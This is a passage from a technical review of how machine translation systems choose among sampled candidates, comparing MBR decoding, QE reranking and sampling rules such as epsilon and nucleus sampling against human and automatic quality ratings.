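The bad translation wins once f exceeds about 35%. It can win without a majority because the good translations agree with each other less closely than the bad ones do.

If 10% of the model's samples contain the error, the share of the pool with the error passes 35% in about 8% of pools of 5 and practically never in pools of 100, so a larger pool protects more reliably against choosing a translation with the error. If 40% of samples contain the error, the share passes 35% in 66% of pools of 5, 82% of pools of 100 and over 99% of pools of 1,000, so a large enough pool makes the wrong choice almost certain.

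All this assumes that the metric penalizes the error. If it scores a translation with a wrong number against correct translations as if the number were right, that translation can be selected even if no other candidate has the same error, however many pseudo-references there are.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the protection MBR decoding offers by replacing some target sentences in the training data with copies of the source, which teaches a model to copy instead of translating. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, roughly 50% of beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of MBR outputs. The metric gave copies much lower average scores than other candidates. The researchers acknowledge that the setting is artificial, since developers can easily remove copies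 from training data. Their conclusion that copies and unrelated sentences are "never selected" is too strong, since MBR decoding still selected some copies.

They also found that MBR decoding protects against hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. When a German–English model trained on medical text translated other kinds of text, it hallucinated less often with MBR decoding than with beam search. MBR decoding scored higher on ChrF in two of the four unfamiliar domains.

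The translations selected by MBR decoding reflected the metric's biases. Müller and Sennrich used several versions of ChrF that weigh missing and extra material differently. For German–French, the selected translations averaged 20.9 tokens with a version that mainly penalizes missing material and 18.0 with one that mainly penalizes extra material, compared with 20.2 for the reference translations. MBR decoding also overused common words, though less than beam search did. Rare words seldom appear in the pseudo-references, so they add little to a translation's score on an overlap metric.

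Automatic metrics showed quality rising steadily between 5 and 100 samples, but on familiar text MBR decoding approached beam search without overtaking it. The study used only overlap metrics for selection, so it does not show how well the protection works with a learned metric.

### Why the top score behaves differently in QE reranking

In QE reranking, adding a candidate leaves every existing score unchanged, so the top score can only stay the same or rise. If an overrated candidate has the top score, good translations elsewhere in the pool don't lower it. Only a candidate with an even higher score can replace it, and that score may also be too high.

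When MBR decoding uses the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references, each added sample changes every candidate's average. An overrated candidate can lose its lead if it scores poorly against the added pseudo-references, and the winning average can fall. In the invented example with the German sentence, adding a fourth candidate that favored the mistranslation lowered the winning average from 0.73 to 0.71. A fall in the winning average, like a rise in the top QE score, therefore does not show whether the selected translation is better or worse.

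### The 2022 experiment with 1,000 samples

Freitag and colleagues were the first to use neural metrics for MBR decoding. They trained a translation model with 375 million parameters on about 57 million sentence pairs, drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence from the model's full distribution, and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. They compared five metrics: sentence-level BLEU, ChrF, YiSi, which compares word representations from a pretrained language model, and two versions of BLEURT. Professional translators then rated the outputs with MQM. The English–German results were:

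| Output | BLEURT v0.2 score (higher is better) | MQM error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with sentence-level BLEU | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with ChrF | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | 75.6 | 0.388 |

Both BLEURT versions significantly improved on beam search. With v0.2, major errors involving terminology or words unsuitable for the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. For German–English, beam search had an error score of only 0.345. BLEURT v0.1 lowered it to 0.302 and v0.2 to 0.272, but these differences were not significant.

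The table also shows signs of metric exploitation. The translations selected with BLEURT v0.2 scored higher on that metric than the human translation, although raters gave them more than four times the error score of the human translation. Selection with BLEURT v0.2 still improved the translations overall. MBR decoding with YiSi raised the YiSi score from 85.3 to 86.0 but produced worse translations than beam search.

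The result depended on a good translation model. When the team repeated the experiment with a model of 93 million parameters, MBR decoding scored slightly higher than beam search on BLEURT v0.2 (70.5 against 69.7), but raters, now using the scale from 0 to 6, scored its translations much lower (3.55 against 4.31). Comparing samples with each other did not prevent this loss of quality, and the selection metric did not detect it.

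Raters also placed QE reranking below beam search, even with the larger model's samples. The table sets their ratings beside the scores from the two COMET-QE versions:

| Output | Score on COMET-QE 2020 | Score on COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
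| Reranking with COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Both COMET-QE versions scored their own selections above beam search output and above a human translation, which scored 39.7 with one version and 11.4 with the other. The researchers' explanation, that QE reranking does not compare candidates with one another, is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this factor because MBR decoding and QE reranking also used different metrics. Some of the difference may come from COMET-QE being a weaker metric than BLEURT.

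Newer metrics have changed how QE reranking compares with MBR decoding. *Unveiling the Power of Source* (Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) used CometKiwi for QE reranking and COMET for MBR decoding. With 400 English–German candidates from beam search, QE reranking scored 86.48 on xCOMET, MBR decoding 85.74 and beam search alone 84.89. QE reranking also scored better than MBR decoding on MetricX. With 128 samples from TowerInstruct-13B, a language model tuned for translation, MBR decoding scored slightly higher than QE reranking on xCOMET in English–German (89.19 against 88.76) and slightly lower in Chinese–English (90.39 against 90.64).

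These candidates came from beam search or from sampling that excludes improbable tokens, so the pools probably contained far fewer unrelated sentences than the 2022 lists. Lyu and colleagues did not use human raters, and CometKiwi and xCOMET belong to the same family of metrics. The results show that the 2022 ratings can't safely be generalized to all QE reranking, but they don't show that people would prefer its output.

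Lyu and colleagues also gave QE reranking something like pseudo-references by paraphrasing the source sentence 16 times and averaging each candidate's QE score over the original and the paraphrases. This raised the English–German xCOMET score from 86.48 to 86.73. Averaging can reduce errors that depend on how the source is worded. But if the metric overrates a fluent, unrelated sentence for every version of the source, reranking will still select it.

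### Choosing the two sizes separately

Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that the candidates and pseudo-references need not be the same samples. It may take many candidates to find a good translation but far fewer pseudo-references to judge each one. They tested this on translation between English and each of German, Romanian and Nepali, using BEER, a trained but non-neural metric that needs little computation.

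When the same samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references, BEER scores rose steadily as the number of samples grew from 30 to 405. The largest setting takes 405² = 164,025 metric evaluations per sentence. Using 1,005 candidates and 100 pseudo-references takes 100,500 and gave higher BEER scores for every language pair. Using very few pseudo-references noticeably lowered quality and made the results less stable.

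Their coarse-to-fine method reduces the cost further. In the main version:

1. The system draws 405 candidates.
2. It scores each one against 50 pseudo-references with a cheap measure of word overlap.
3. It keeps the best 50 candidates and scores them with BEER against 100 pseudo-references.

The last step needs 5,000 BEER evaluations. About the same computation would allow the system to score all 405 candidates with BEER against only 13 pseudo-references. The coarse-to-fine method beat that alternative by 0.4 to 1.1 BEER points, depending on the language pair. In English–German, it reduced selection time to 726 seconds, from 23,156 seconds when all 405 samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references. Generating the samples still took more than two hours, whereas beam search took 194 seconds in total.

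BLEU scores rose along with BEER scores as the pools grew, which Eikema and Aziz took as a sign that the method was not overfitting to BEER. This is weak evidence, because both metrics reward similarity to a reference's surface form and the study had no human ratings. In English–German, beam search still scored higher on BLEU than the best coarse-to-fine setting.

Eikema and Aziz recognize that a bad translation might exploit the metric, but consider this unlikely because the model should give such translations little probability. Low probability prevents them from dominating the pseudo-references, but it does much less to keep them out of the candidate pool. A large pool is likely to include even rare outputs, and a bad translation may need to appear only once to be selected.

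Freitag and colleagues also varied the numbers of candidates and pseudo-references, using BLEURT as the metric. Random subsets of 8 samples for English–German and 13 for German–English, used as both candidates and pseudo-references, were enough to beat beam search. With all 1,000 candidates, 5 pseudo-references already gave a large improvement in English–German and reduced the number of BLEURT evaluations per sentence from a million to 5,000. Cutting the number of candidates did more harm than cutting the number of pseudo-references. Random subsets also did better than the samples with the highest model probability. The BLEURT score was still rising at 1,000 samples, and the researchers expected larger pools to raise it further.

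They measured all these differences with BLEURT v0.2, which was also the selection metric. One would expect BLEURT scores to rise with more candidates, whether or not the translations improve. Raters assessed only the full lists, so the experiment does not show how human judgement changes between 8 and 1,000 samples.

Another test swapped the lists produced by the larger and smaller translation models:

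| Candidates from | Pseudo-references from | BLEURT v0.2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Larger model | 79.0 |
| Larger model | Smaller model | 76.2 |
| Smaller model | Larger model | 73.0 |
| Smaller model | Smaller model | 70.5 |

The smaller model hurt results more when it supplied the candidates than when it supplied the pseudo-references. Better pseudo-references can make the metric more likely to select a good translation, but only if the candidate pool contains one. Human raters did not assess the settings that mixed the two models.

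### The bias–diversity account

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, analyse MBR decoding as an ensemble, in which each pseudo-reference contributes a separate estimate of a candidate's quality. Let û be the quality that humans would assign to a candidate, u_j its metric score against pseudo-reference j, and ū the average of those scores. Then

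$$(\hat{u} - \bar{u})^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (\hat{u} - u_j)^2 \; - \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (\bar{u} - u_j)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the MBR score. The paper calls the first term on the right bias and the second diversity, and averages both over all candidates. Because diversity is subtracted, greater diversity reduces the error if bias stays the same.

Suppose a candidate's true quality is 0.60 and its scores against three pseudo-references are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Bias and diversity are both 0.027, so the squared error is zero. The score that is too high cancels the one that is too low. If the scores are instead 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, bias is 0.047 and diversity is only 0.007. The squared error is then 0.04, because every score is too high.

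The two terms are hard to change independently. If every score were exactly right, bias would be zero, but so would diversity. Spreading the scores out increases both. With independent pseudo-references, systematic error b and variance σ², the expected values are:

$$\text{bias} = b^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{diversity} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right), \qquad \text{error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

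Adding pseudo-references leaves the bias term unchanged and raises diversity towards σ². As before, this reduces sampling noise but does not remove b².

Variety matters more when the pseudo-references resemble each other, because their errors then tend to be in the same direction. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the sampling variance with 64 pseudo-references is about 0.51σ², roughly what two independent ones would give. More varied samples can lower that correlation, but they can also increase b if many of them are poor translations.

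Kamigaito and colleagues also use information theory to prove that extra samples do not guarantee a better choice in general. If the samples are independent once the correct choice is known, adding more cannot raise the bounds on the probability of a wrong choice, and each new sample lowers them by less than the one before.

The experiments covered translation, summarization and image captioning. They fixed the number of candidates at 64, varied the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 64, and used five methods to generate the pseudo-references. Settings with lower estimated error generally produced better output. Ancestral sampling usually had the highest bias, but it sometimes produced the best results because its diversity was also high.

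Using more pseudo-references made little difference in translation. With ancestral sampling, increasing the number from 4 to 64 raised the COMET score from 85.7 to 85.9 in English–German and from 87.4 to 87.5 in English–Russian. On one captioning benchmark, the same change raised the score from 42.9 to 48.6.

The tests cannot show whether people would judge the selected translations to be better. Kamigaito and colleagues used COMET both to select the translations and to evaluate them, and they estimated human quality by applying COMET to human references. The tests would therefore not detect an error that COMET makes on both model samples and human references. The estimated error is also an average over all 64 candidates, whereas selection depends on the error of the selected candidate. The researchers acknowledge that their decomposition does not explain the effect of more varied candidates.

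They also tried to add diversity through the metric by training eight versions of COMET from different random starting points and averaging their scores. With 64 pseudo-references, this raised the English–German score from 85.9 to 86.1. All eight versions learned from the same human ratings, so averaging them could cancel mistakes specific to one training run but not those caused by gaps in the ratings.

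## How sampling rules and temperature change what is selected

The sampling rule and temperature together largely determine how many good and bad translations a pool of a given size contains, and changing them requires no extra computation.

### Why improbable tokens get into the pool

A translation model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, even tokens that make no sense. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace this to training. The training penalty for a word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which would be infinite for a probability of zero. A model that can't tell which words are impossible therefore does best to spread a little probability over all of them. The paper describes the result as a mixture:

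$$P(y_t) = \lambda \, P^*(y_t) + (1-\lambda) \, Q(y_t)$$

Here P* is the true distribution of the next token, Q is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Real models only roughly fit this description, but it explains why a very low probability is weak evidence about whether a token makes sense.

A small chance of sampling an improbable token at each step accumulates over a whole translation. Suppose that the least probable tokens, the tail of the distribution, have a combined probability of 2% at every step. A 30-token translation contains none of them with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so about 45% of samples contain at least one. In a pool of 1,024, that is about 465 candidates.

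One such token can also spoil the rest of the sentence, because the model has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data. Hewitt and colleagues showed this with a simple language model that predicts each word from the previous four. After they mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution, its output turned into a string of unrelated words as soon as the model drew a word that did not belong.

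### Four sampling rules

The table shows four rules applied to the German sentence about the outbreak, with invented probabilities. The model has already produced "The outbreak came" and must choose the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Next token | Ancestral | Top-k, k = 5 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Epsilon, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as (no surprise) | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.659 | 0.632 |
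| with ("announcement") | 0.310 | 0.316 | 0.341 | 0.326 |
| on (cue) | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.042 |
| predictably | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| yesterday | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 31,995 tokens together | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ancestral sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. The other three rules keep an allowed set of tokens, A, and give every other token a probability of zero. They then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1:

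$$P_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{z \in A} P(z)} \quad \text{for } y \in A$$

The rules differ in how they choose A:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Top-}k: &\quad A = \text{the } k \text{ most probable tokens} \\
\text{Nucleus}: &\quad A = \text{the smallest set with } \textstyle\sum_{y \in A} P(y) \ge p \\
\text{Epsilon}: &\quad A = \{\, y : P(y) \ge \varepsilon \,\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens, which can be too many when the model is confident and too few when many continuations are reasonable. In the table, it keeps "yesterday", which would add a date that the source does not mention.

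Nucleus sampling adapts to the model's confidence, but it can remove fairly probable tokens. In the table, "as" and "with" together cover 91% of the probability, so the rule drops "on" and rules out the good translation "on cue". Hewitt and colleagues give a real example from GPT-2, an early language model. After "Donald", the model gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 excluded every other next token.

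When the model is uncertain, nucleus sampling can include so many unlikely tokens that the model has a good chance of choosing one. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, show one step of an English–German translation where only five tokens had a probability of at least 2%. Together, those five had 78.6%, so nucleus sampling had to add another 11.4 percentage points from less likely tokens to reach 90%. If these tokens averaged 0.1%, it would need 114 of them. In another of the paper's examples, it took almost 400 tokens to reach 90%.

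Epsilon sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, compares each token's probability with a threshold separately, so it excludes improbable tokens however many there are. In the table, it keeps "on" and removes "yesterday". In the English–German example, it would keep five tokens. With a threshold of 0.02, it can keep at most 50 tokens, because 51 tokens with at least 2% each would total more than 100%.

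Hewitt and colleagues did not recommend epsilon sampling for open-ended writing. A story can continue in thousands of ways after "The", and nucleus sampling on GPT-2 allowed more than ten thousand tokens there, while any practical epsilon allows far fewer. They preferred eta sampling, which lowers the probability threshold when the distribution is flat. In a comparison of long texts, people preferred eta sampling in 53% of cases and nucleus sampling in 40%.

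Freitag and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less in translation, where the source sentence limits what can come next. This constraint also helps explain why translation can use a much higher threshold. The translation experiments used an epsilon threshold of 0.02, whereas Hewitt and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.001.

### What temperature does

Temperature, written τ, changes the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. The model chooses each one with probability proportional to

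$$P(y)^{1/\tau}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. In the example, epsilon sampling at temperature 2 gives "as", "with" and "on" probabilities of 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.21 and 0.003. Higher temperatures therefore produce more varied translations, and more of them contain "on cue".

With ancestral sampling, a higher temperature also shifts probability to the tail. If the 31,995 other tokens in the table all had the same probability, raising the temperature to 1.2 would increase their combined probability from 2% to 16%, and raising it to 2 would increase it to 93%. An even spread is the worst case. In practice, a few tokens hold much of the tail's probability, but the effect can still be severe. Freitag and colleagues report that at temperature 2, MBR decoding with 1,024 samples scored about 45 on BLEURT with ancestral sampling,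 65 with top-k and 70 with nucleus sampling, compared with 74.4 for beam search.

Epsilon sampling scored 79.6 at the same temperature. The paper's formula applies the threshold to the model's original probabilities, before temperature scaling, so the word "predictably", with a probability of 0.018, is excluded at any temperature. Temperature only redistributes probability among the tokens that pass the threshold.

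Two systems with the same epsilon and temperature settings can produce different pools if one applies the temperature before the threshold and the other applies it after. In the example, applying a temperature of 2 to the whole distribution first would lower the probability of "on" from 4% to 0.7%, because the tail would hold most of the total probability. A threshold of 0.02 would then remove "on".

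### What epsilon sampling gets wrong

Removing improbable tokens reduces the rate of bad outputs, the p in the product Np, but it also removes correct rare words. Hewitt and colleagues warn that such methods could stop a model from mentioning topics or names that are already rare.

Suppose the correct name in a translation has a probability of 1%. A pool of 64 ancestral samples contains it about 47% of the time, and a pool of 1,024 contains it about ten times on average. A probability threshold of 0.02 excludes it from a pool of any size. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the coverage coefficient for that translation then becomes infinite, so adding candidates cannot help.

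This loss probably matters more for QE reranking than for MBR decoding. In QE reranking, a single candidate with the correct name can be selected if the metric scores it higher for having that name. In MBR decoding, only about 1% of the pseudo-references would contain the name, so the candidate would often not be selected even if it were sampled.

The threshold may also remove more valid words in some languages than in others. Hewitt and colleagues tested only English and expected different distributions in languages with many word forms. If a word has a total probability of 10% split equally among six endings, each form has about 1.7%, and the threshold removes all six. Models that produce the stem and the ending as separate tokens would avoid some of this problem.

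Epsilon sampling also does not remove probable mistakes. Beam search's literal translation of the outbreak sentence had a total probability of about 6%, so every token in it had at least that probability. A threshold of 0.02 cannot remove this translation, so only the metric can filter it out.

### The 2023 study with professional translators

The earlier experiment with 1,000 ancestral samples, also led by Freitag, did not compare sampling rules. For the 2023 comparison, Freitag and colleagues trained models with 581 million parameters to translate English to and from German and Chinese. They used 625 million sentence pairs for German and 1.32 billion for Chinese. For each sentence in a news test set, the models drew 1,024 samples under each setting, and MBR decoding with BLEURT selected one. The researchers compared the results with beam search of width 4. Four to seven professional translators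 per language pair rated the outputs with MQM.

Because rating every setting would have cost too much, the researchers tried many settings on English–German and used BLEURT alone to choose one or two for each rule. For epsilon sampling, a threshold of 0.02 and a temperature of 2 scored highest. They also included temperature 1 to see the effect of the higher temperature. They used the same settings for the other three language pairs.

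Each cell gives the BLEURT score, where higher is better, followed by the MQM error score, where lower is better.

| Output | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 0.02, τ = 1 | 78.6 / **1.04** | 67.2 / **3.61** | 76.1 / **1.07** | 70.2 / **3.02** |
| Top-k 10, τ = 1 | 79.0 / 1.13 | 67.8 / 3.97 | 76.3 / 1.31 | 70.4 / 3.12 |
| Top-k 50, τ = 1 | 79.1 / 1.15 | 68.5 / 4.10 | 76.3 / 1.38 | 70.2 / 3.29 |
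| Ancestral, τ = 1 | 78.9 / 1.16 | 68.5 / 4.12 | 76.2 / 1.40 | 70.1 / 3.49 |
| Nucleus 0.9, τ = 1.5 | 78.9 / 1.25 | 68.6 / 4.09 | 76.3 / 1.22 | 69.8 / 3.57 |
| Epsilon 0.02, τ = 2 | 79.6 / 1.26 | 68.9 / 4.40 | 76.4 / 1.25 | 70.1 / 3.38 |
| Beam search | 74.4 / 1.36 | 61.9 / 4.77 | 74.5 / 1.43 | 65.8 / 3.61 |
| Human translation | 76.1 / 0.55 | 63.5 / 1.86 | 73.5 / 1.26 | 69.6 / 1.53 |

(Bold marks the lowest error score among the machine outputs.)

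Epsilon sampling at temperature 1 produced the fewest errors of any machine translation method in all four language pairs. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except with top-k 10 in Chinese–English. In German–English, epsilon sampling also produced significantly fewer errors than the human translation, which contained many mistakes.

The two epsilon settings give the clearest evidence of metric exploitation because they differ only in temperature. In English–German, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the BLEURT score from 78.6 to 79.6, but it also increased the error score from 1.04 to 1.26, so about two-thirds of the improvement over beam search was lost. A developer who relied on BLEURT would have chosen the worse setting, and the better one was included in the human evaluation only for comparison.

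Across the six MBR settings, those with higher BLEURT scores also tended to contain more errors. The correlation between BLEURT and the MQM error score is 0.72 in English–German, 0.95 in English–Chinese and 0.40 in German–English. Six settings are too few for a precise estimate, and in German–English the BLEURT scores differ by only 0.3.

Chinese–English does not follow this pattern and has a correlation of −0.80. Top-k 10 had the highest BLEURT score and the second-fewest errors, while nucleus sampling had the lowest BLEURT score of the MBR settings and the most errors. Raising the temperature of epsilon sampling lowered BLEURT slightly, from 70.2 to 70.1, and raised the error score from 3.02 to 3.38, so the higher temperature was worse on both the metric and the raters' scores.

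BLEURT also correctly ranked beam search last among the machine outputs in every language pair, since beam search always had the highest error score. Its BLEURT score was well below those of the MBR settings, which differed much less from each other. BLEURT was therefore useful for deciding whether to use MBR decoding, but usually poor at identifying the best sampling setting.

COMET, which was not used for selection, did somewhat better. Among the MBR settings, epsilon sampling at temperature 1 had the highest or joint-highest COMET score in every pair except English–Chinese, where nucleus sampling scored highest. The epsilon setting also had the highest BLEU and ChrF scores among the MBR settings in all four pairs. However, BLEU scores were also higher for beam search than for MBR decoding, so BLEU was no better as a general measure of quality.

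### How far the ratings support epsilon sampling

The study does not fully separate the effects of the sampling rule and the temperature. The raters saw nucleus sampling only at temperature 1.5, so its difference from epsilon sampling at temperature 1 could come from either. The fairest comparison is between epsilon, top-k and ancestral sampling, all at temperature 1. Epsilon sampling had fewer errors than the other two in every language pair, though its advantage over top-k 10 in Chinese–English could be due to chance.

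Raters assessed no setting with a temperature below 1. Ancestral sampling at a temperature of 0.75, for example, also makes tail tokens less likely and might have achieved much of the same improvement. Raters assessed only one value of epsilon, 0.02, so the study does not show that it is the best threshold.

Choosing the settings with BLEURT also favours those whose errors BLEURT does not detect, and it may have excluded better versions of the other rules. The researchers acknowledge that some unrated translations may have been better than the ones they sent to raters.

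Among the MBR settings in English–German, the translations the model considered more probable tended to contain fewer errors. Those selected from the epsilon pool at temperature 1 had an average log-probability of −10.8, compared with −13.6 to −20.5 for the other MBR settings. But beam search had the highest log-probability, −5.4, and the most errors of any machine output, while the human translations had the lowest, −30.6, and the fewest errors. The model's probabilities therefore do not seem to fully explain the result.

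Human translations were less probable than any MBR output in all four language pairs, so good translations can clearly be improbable. But many of the model's improbable samples are bad, and BLEURT does not distinguish them from the good ones reliably enough. Epsilon sampling avoids much of this problem by keeping both out of the pool. A better metric might therefore justify a lower epsilon threshold.

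Freitag and colleagues also found that 1,024 epsilon samples together covered more of the model's total probability than samples from the other rules. They suggest this might indicate more varied translations, but it could equally mean that each epsilon sample is more probable, which would increase the total even without more variety.

### Why the best temperature depends on pool size

Before the human evaluation, the researchers measured how BLEURT scores changed with pool size at different temperatures. In small pools, lower temperatures gave higher scores under all four sampling rules. In large pools, higher temperatures usually gave higher scores, although with top-k sampling the scores became almost identical across temperatures.

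Lowering the temperature improves the average candidate but makes the candidates less varied. The average matters more in a small pool, which offers few chances to draw an unusually good candidate, but variety matters more in a large pool, where the metric can select from the extremes.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the candidates' metric scores are normally distributed, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 2 at a low temperature, and an average of 66 and a standard deviation of 4 at a high temperature. Suppose also that both averages are accurate, but that only 40% of a candidate's advantage over the average is real.

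| Pool size | Top score, low temperature | Top score, high temperature | True quality, low temperature | True quality, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| 64 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| 1,024 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 71.2 |

The high temperature starts to score better on the metric at about 27 candidates, but it would need more than two million to give better true quality. The metric's errors make variety look more valuable than it is, so tuning the temperature on the selection metric tends to set it too high. This bias grows with pool size.

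The example treats each candidate's score as fixed, as in QE reranking. In MBR decoding, raising the sampling temperature also changes the pseudo-references, so the metric scores each candidate against poorer translations. A developer could sample the candidates at a high temperature and the pseudo-references at a lower one, but Freitag and colleagues did not test this.

The English–German ratings at 1,024 candidates fit the example, since the higher-temperature epsilon setting scored better on BLEURT but was rated worse by people. No one rated translations selected from smaller pools, so the study does not show whether people would also prefer different temperatures at different pool sizes. The researchers planned to test smaller pools in future work.

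### Where the serious errors occurred

To see why epsilon sampling helped, the researchers looked up the model's probabilities for words that raters had marked as major errors. One German–English example was *Ein Sicherheitsdienst überwacht das Ausgehverbot* ("A security service is monitoring the curfew"). With epsilon sampling, MBR decoding selected "A security guard supervises the curfew." With top-k sampling, it selected a translation in which the guard "keeps watch over the area", and with nucleus sampling, one in which the guard keeps watch "over the premises". Both of these omit the curfew, and the model had given "area" and "premises" probabilities below 0.02.

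In another example, a German minister wanted to inspect other industries after strict rules that were still being planned. The top-k and nucleus translations called the rules "new", which implied that they already existed. The token "new" also had a probability below the threshold of 0.02. In all three of the paper's examples, every major error contained at least one token below this threshold, so epsilon sampling could not have produced those translations.

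These examples show how the threshold can prevent errors, but not how well it separates errors from good choices. The paper does not report how often correct words also fall below 0.02, but the low probabilities of the human translations suggest that many could. If many do, it is not surprising to find an improbable token inside an error, especially an error that covers several words.

### Tests with language models as translators

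Many newer translation systems are general language models trained further on translation. For at least one of them, epsilon sampling at temperature 1 also seems to work better than ancestral sampling or higher temperatures, but the evidence comes from automatic scores on an unusual set of sentences.

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation. The researchers translated about 473,000 English sentences into each of five languages and kept those whose translations an automatic detector flagged as hallucinations. They then drew 40 new candidates for each one and selected one of the candidates. The table shows the results for MBR decoding with a small version of COMET, averaged over the five languages.

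| Sampling setting | CometKiwi score (higher is better) | Outputs without a detected hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral, τ = 1 | 67.1 | 97.3% |
| Epsilon 0.02, τ = 1 | 71.3 | 97.9% |
| Nucleus 0.9, τ = 1.5 | 57.1 | 94.8% |
| Epsilon 0.02, τ = 2 | 55.4 | 94.2% |

Epsilon sampling raised the CometKiwi score by 4.2 points at temperature 1. QE reranking with a COMET model showed a similar gain, from 69.2 to 72.7. At temperature 2, however, epsilon sampling scored even lower than the heated nucleus setting. In the 2023 study, by contrast, the hotter epsilon setting had the highest BLEURT score in three of four language pairs. The smaller pool may partly explain this difference, since Freitag and colleagues also found that high temperatures did badly with few candidates.

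All of these sentences had already caused the model to fail, which happened in only 0.127% of translations on average, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary sentences. The German average is based on only 47 sentences, compared with 2,178 for Chinese. The results also don't show whether raters would confirm the ranking, which matters because automatic scores failed to identify the best setting in 2023.

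Very low temperatures have a different problem. *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation* (2025) tested MBR decoding from Korean to Italian at three temperatures:

| Temperature | Average candidate (COMET) | Selected translation (COMET) | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.94 | 86.57 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 86.55 | 86.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.0 | 86.62 | 86.70 | 0.08 |

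The paper uses temperature 0 because it scored highest, but the selected translations' scores differ by only 0.13 points. The gain from selection almost disappears at low temperatures because the candidates are nearly the same. This similarity limits metric exploitation but also leaves little reason to generate more than one candidate.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders in Chaos*, found a similar limit with Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model. Best-of-N with independent samples stopped working as the temperature approached zero. They also tested getting variety without raising the temperature, by asking the model after each translation to "translate again for a better version", with its earlier attempts still in context. This continued to produce useful candidates even when the model always chose its most probable token.

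Generating repeated attempts in one conversation, rather than independent samples, also changed the kind of translation selected. With 30 candidates at temperature 1 and CometKiwi-XL as the selection metric, the repeated attempts scored better on MetricX than independent samples (2.69 against 3.01, where lower is better). Human annotators found the selected translations more fluent and better in style, but less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source sentence has less influence as the conversation grows. Keeping only the first and most recent translations in the conversation improved both the COMET and MetricX scores, but the human comparison did not include this version.

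The choice of rule may also matter less for models that are more certain of each token. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested epsilon thresholds of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 on speech recognition. MBR decoding beat beam search with all three, and the threshold made little difference. The paper's explanation is that translation allows more synonyms and rephrasings, which flatten the distribution. By the same reasoning, a translation model with little probability in the tail would gain less from epsilon sampling.

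Recent studies use different sampling rules. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.02 to draw pools of 20 candidates from Tower-v2, a language model for translation. Chen and colleagues used ancestral sampling at temperature 1.2 to draw pools of up to 512 candidates. Neither choice was based on a comparison with human ratings.

A newer option is min-p sampling, which *Energy-Conscious LLM Decoding* (2025) lists among current methods. It sets the threshold as a fraction of the most probable token's probability. With a fraction of 0.05, the threshold in the outbreak example would be 0.03, and min-p would keep the same three tokens as epsilon sampling. If the most probable token had only 10%, the threshold would fall to 0.005, and min-p would keep more of the rare words. This could reduce the drawback of a fixed epsilon, but it could also readmit the tokens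 that led to the major errors in the 2023 examples. None of these studies tested min-p on translation.

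## Beam width, n-best lists and search guided by the metric

Beam search can also fill a candidate pool, without random sampling. Developers widen the beam either to find a more probable translation to output or to give a metric a longer list to choose from, and the width has different effects in the two cases.

### How beam search works

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the standard algorithm:

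1. The search starts from an empty translation with a log-probability of 0.
2. It extends each unfinished translation with every token in the vocabulary and adds the token's log-probability to the score.
3. It keeps the k highest-scoring results and discards the rest. Finished translations, which end with a special end token, compete for these places unchanged.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the highest-scoring translation is a finished one.

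The number k is the beam width. A search with a width of 1 is called greedy search. The table continues the outbreak example from the point where the model has produced "The outbreak came". All the probabilities are invented, and those for the first step are the same as before.

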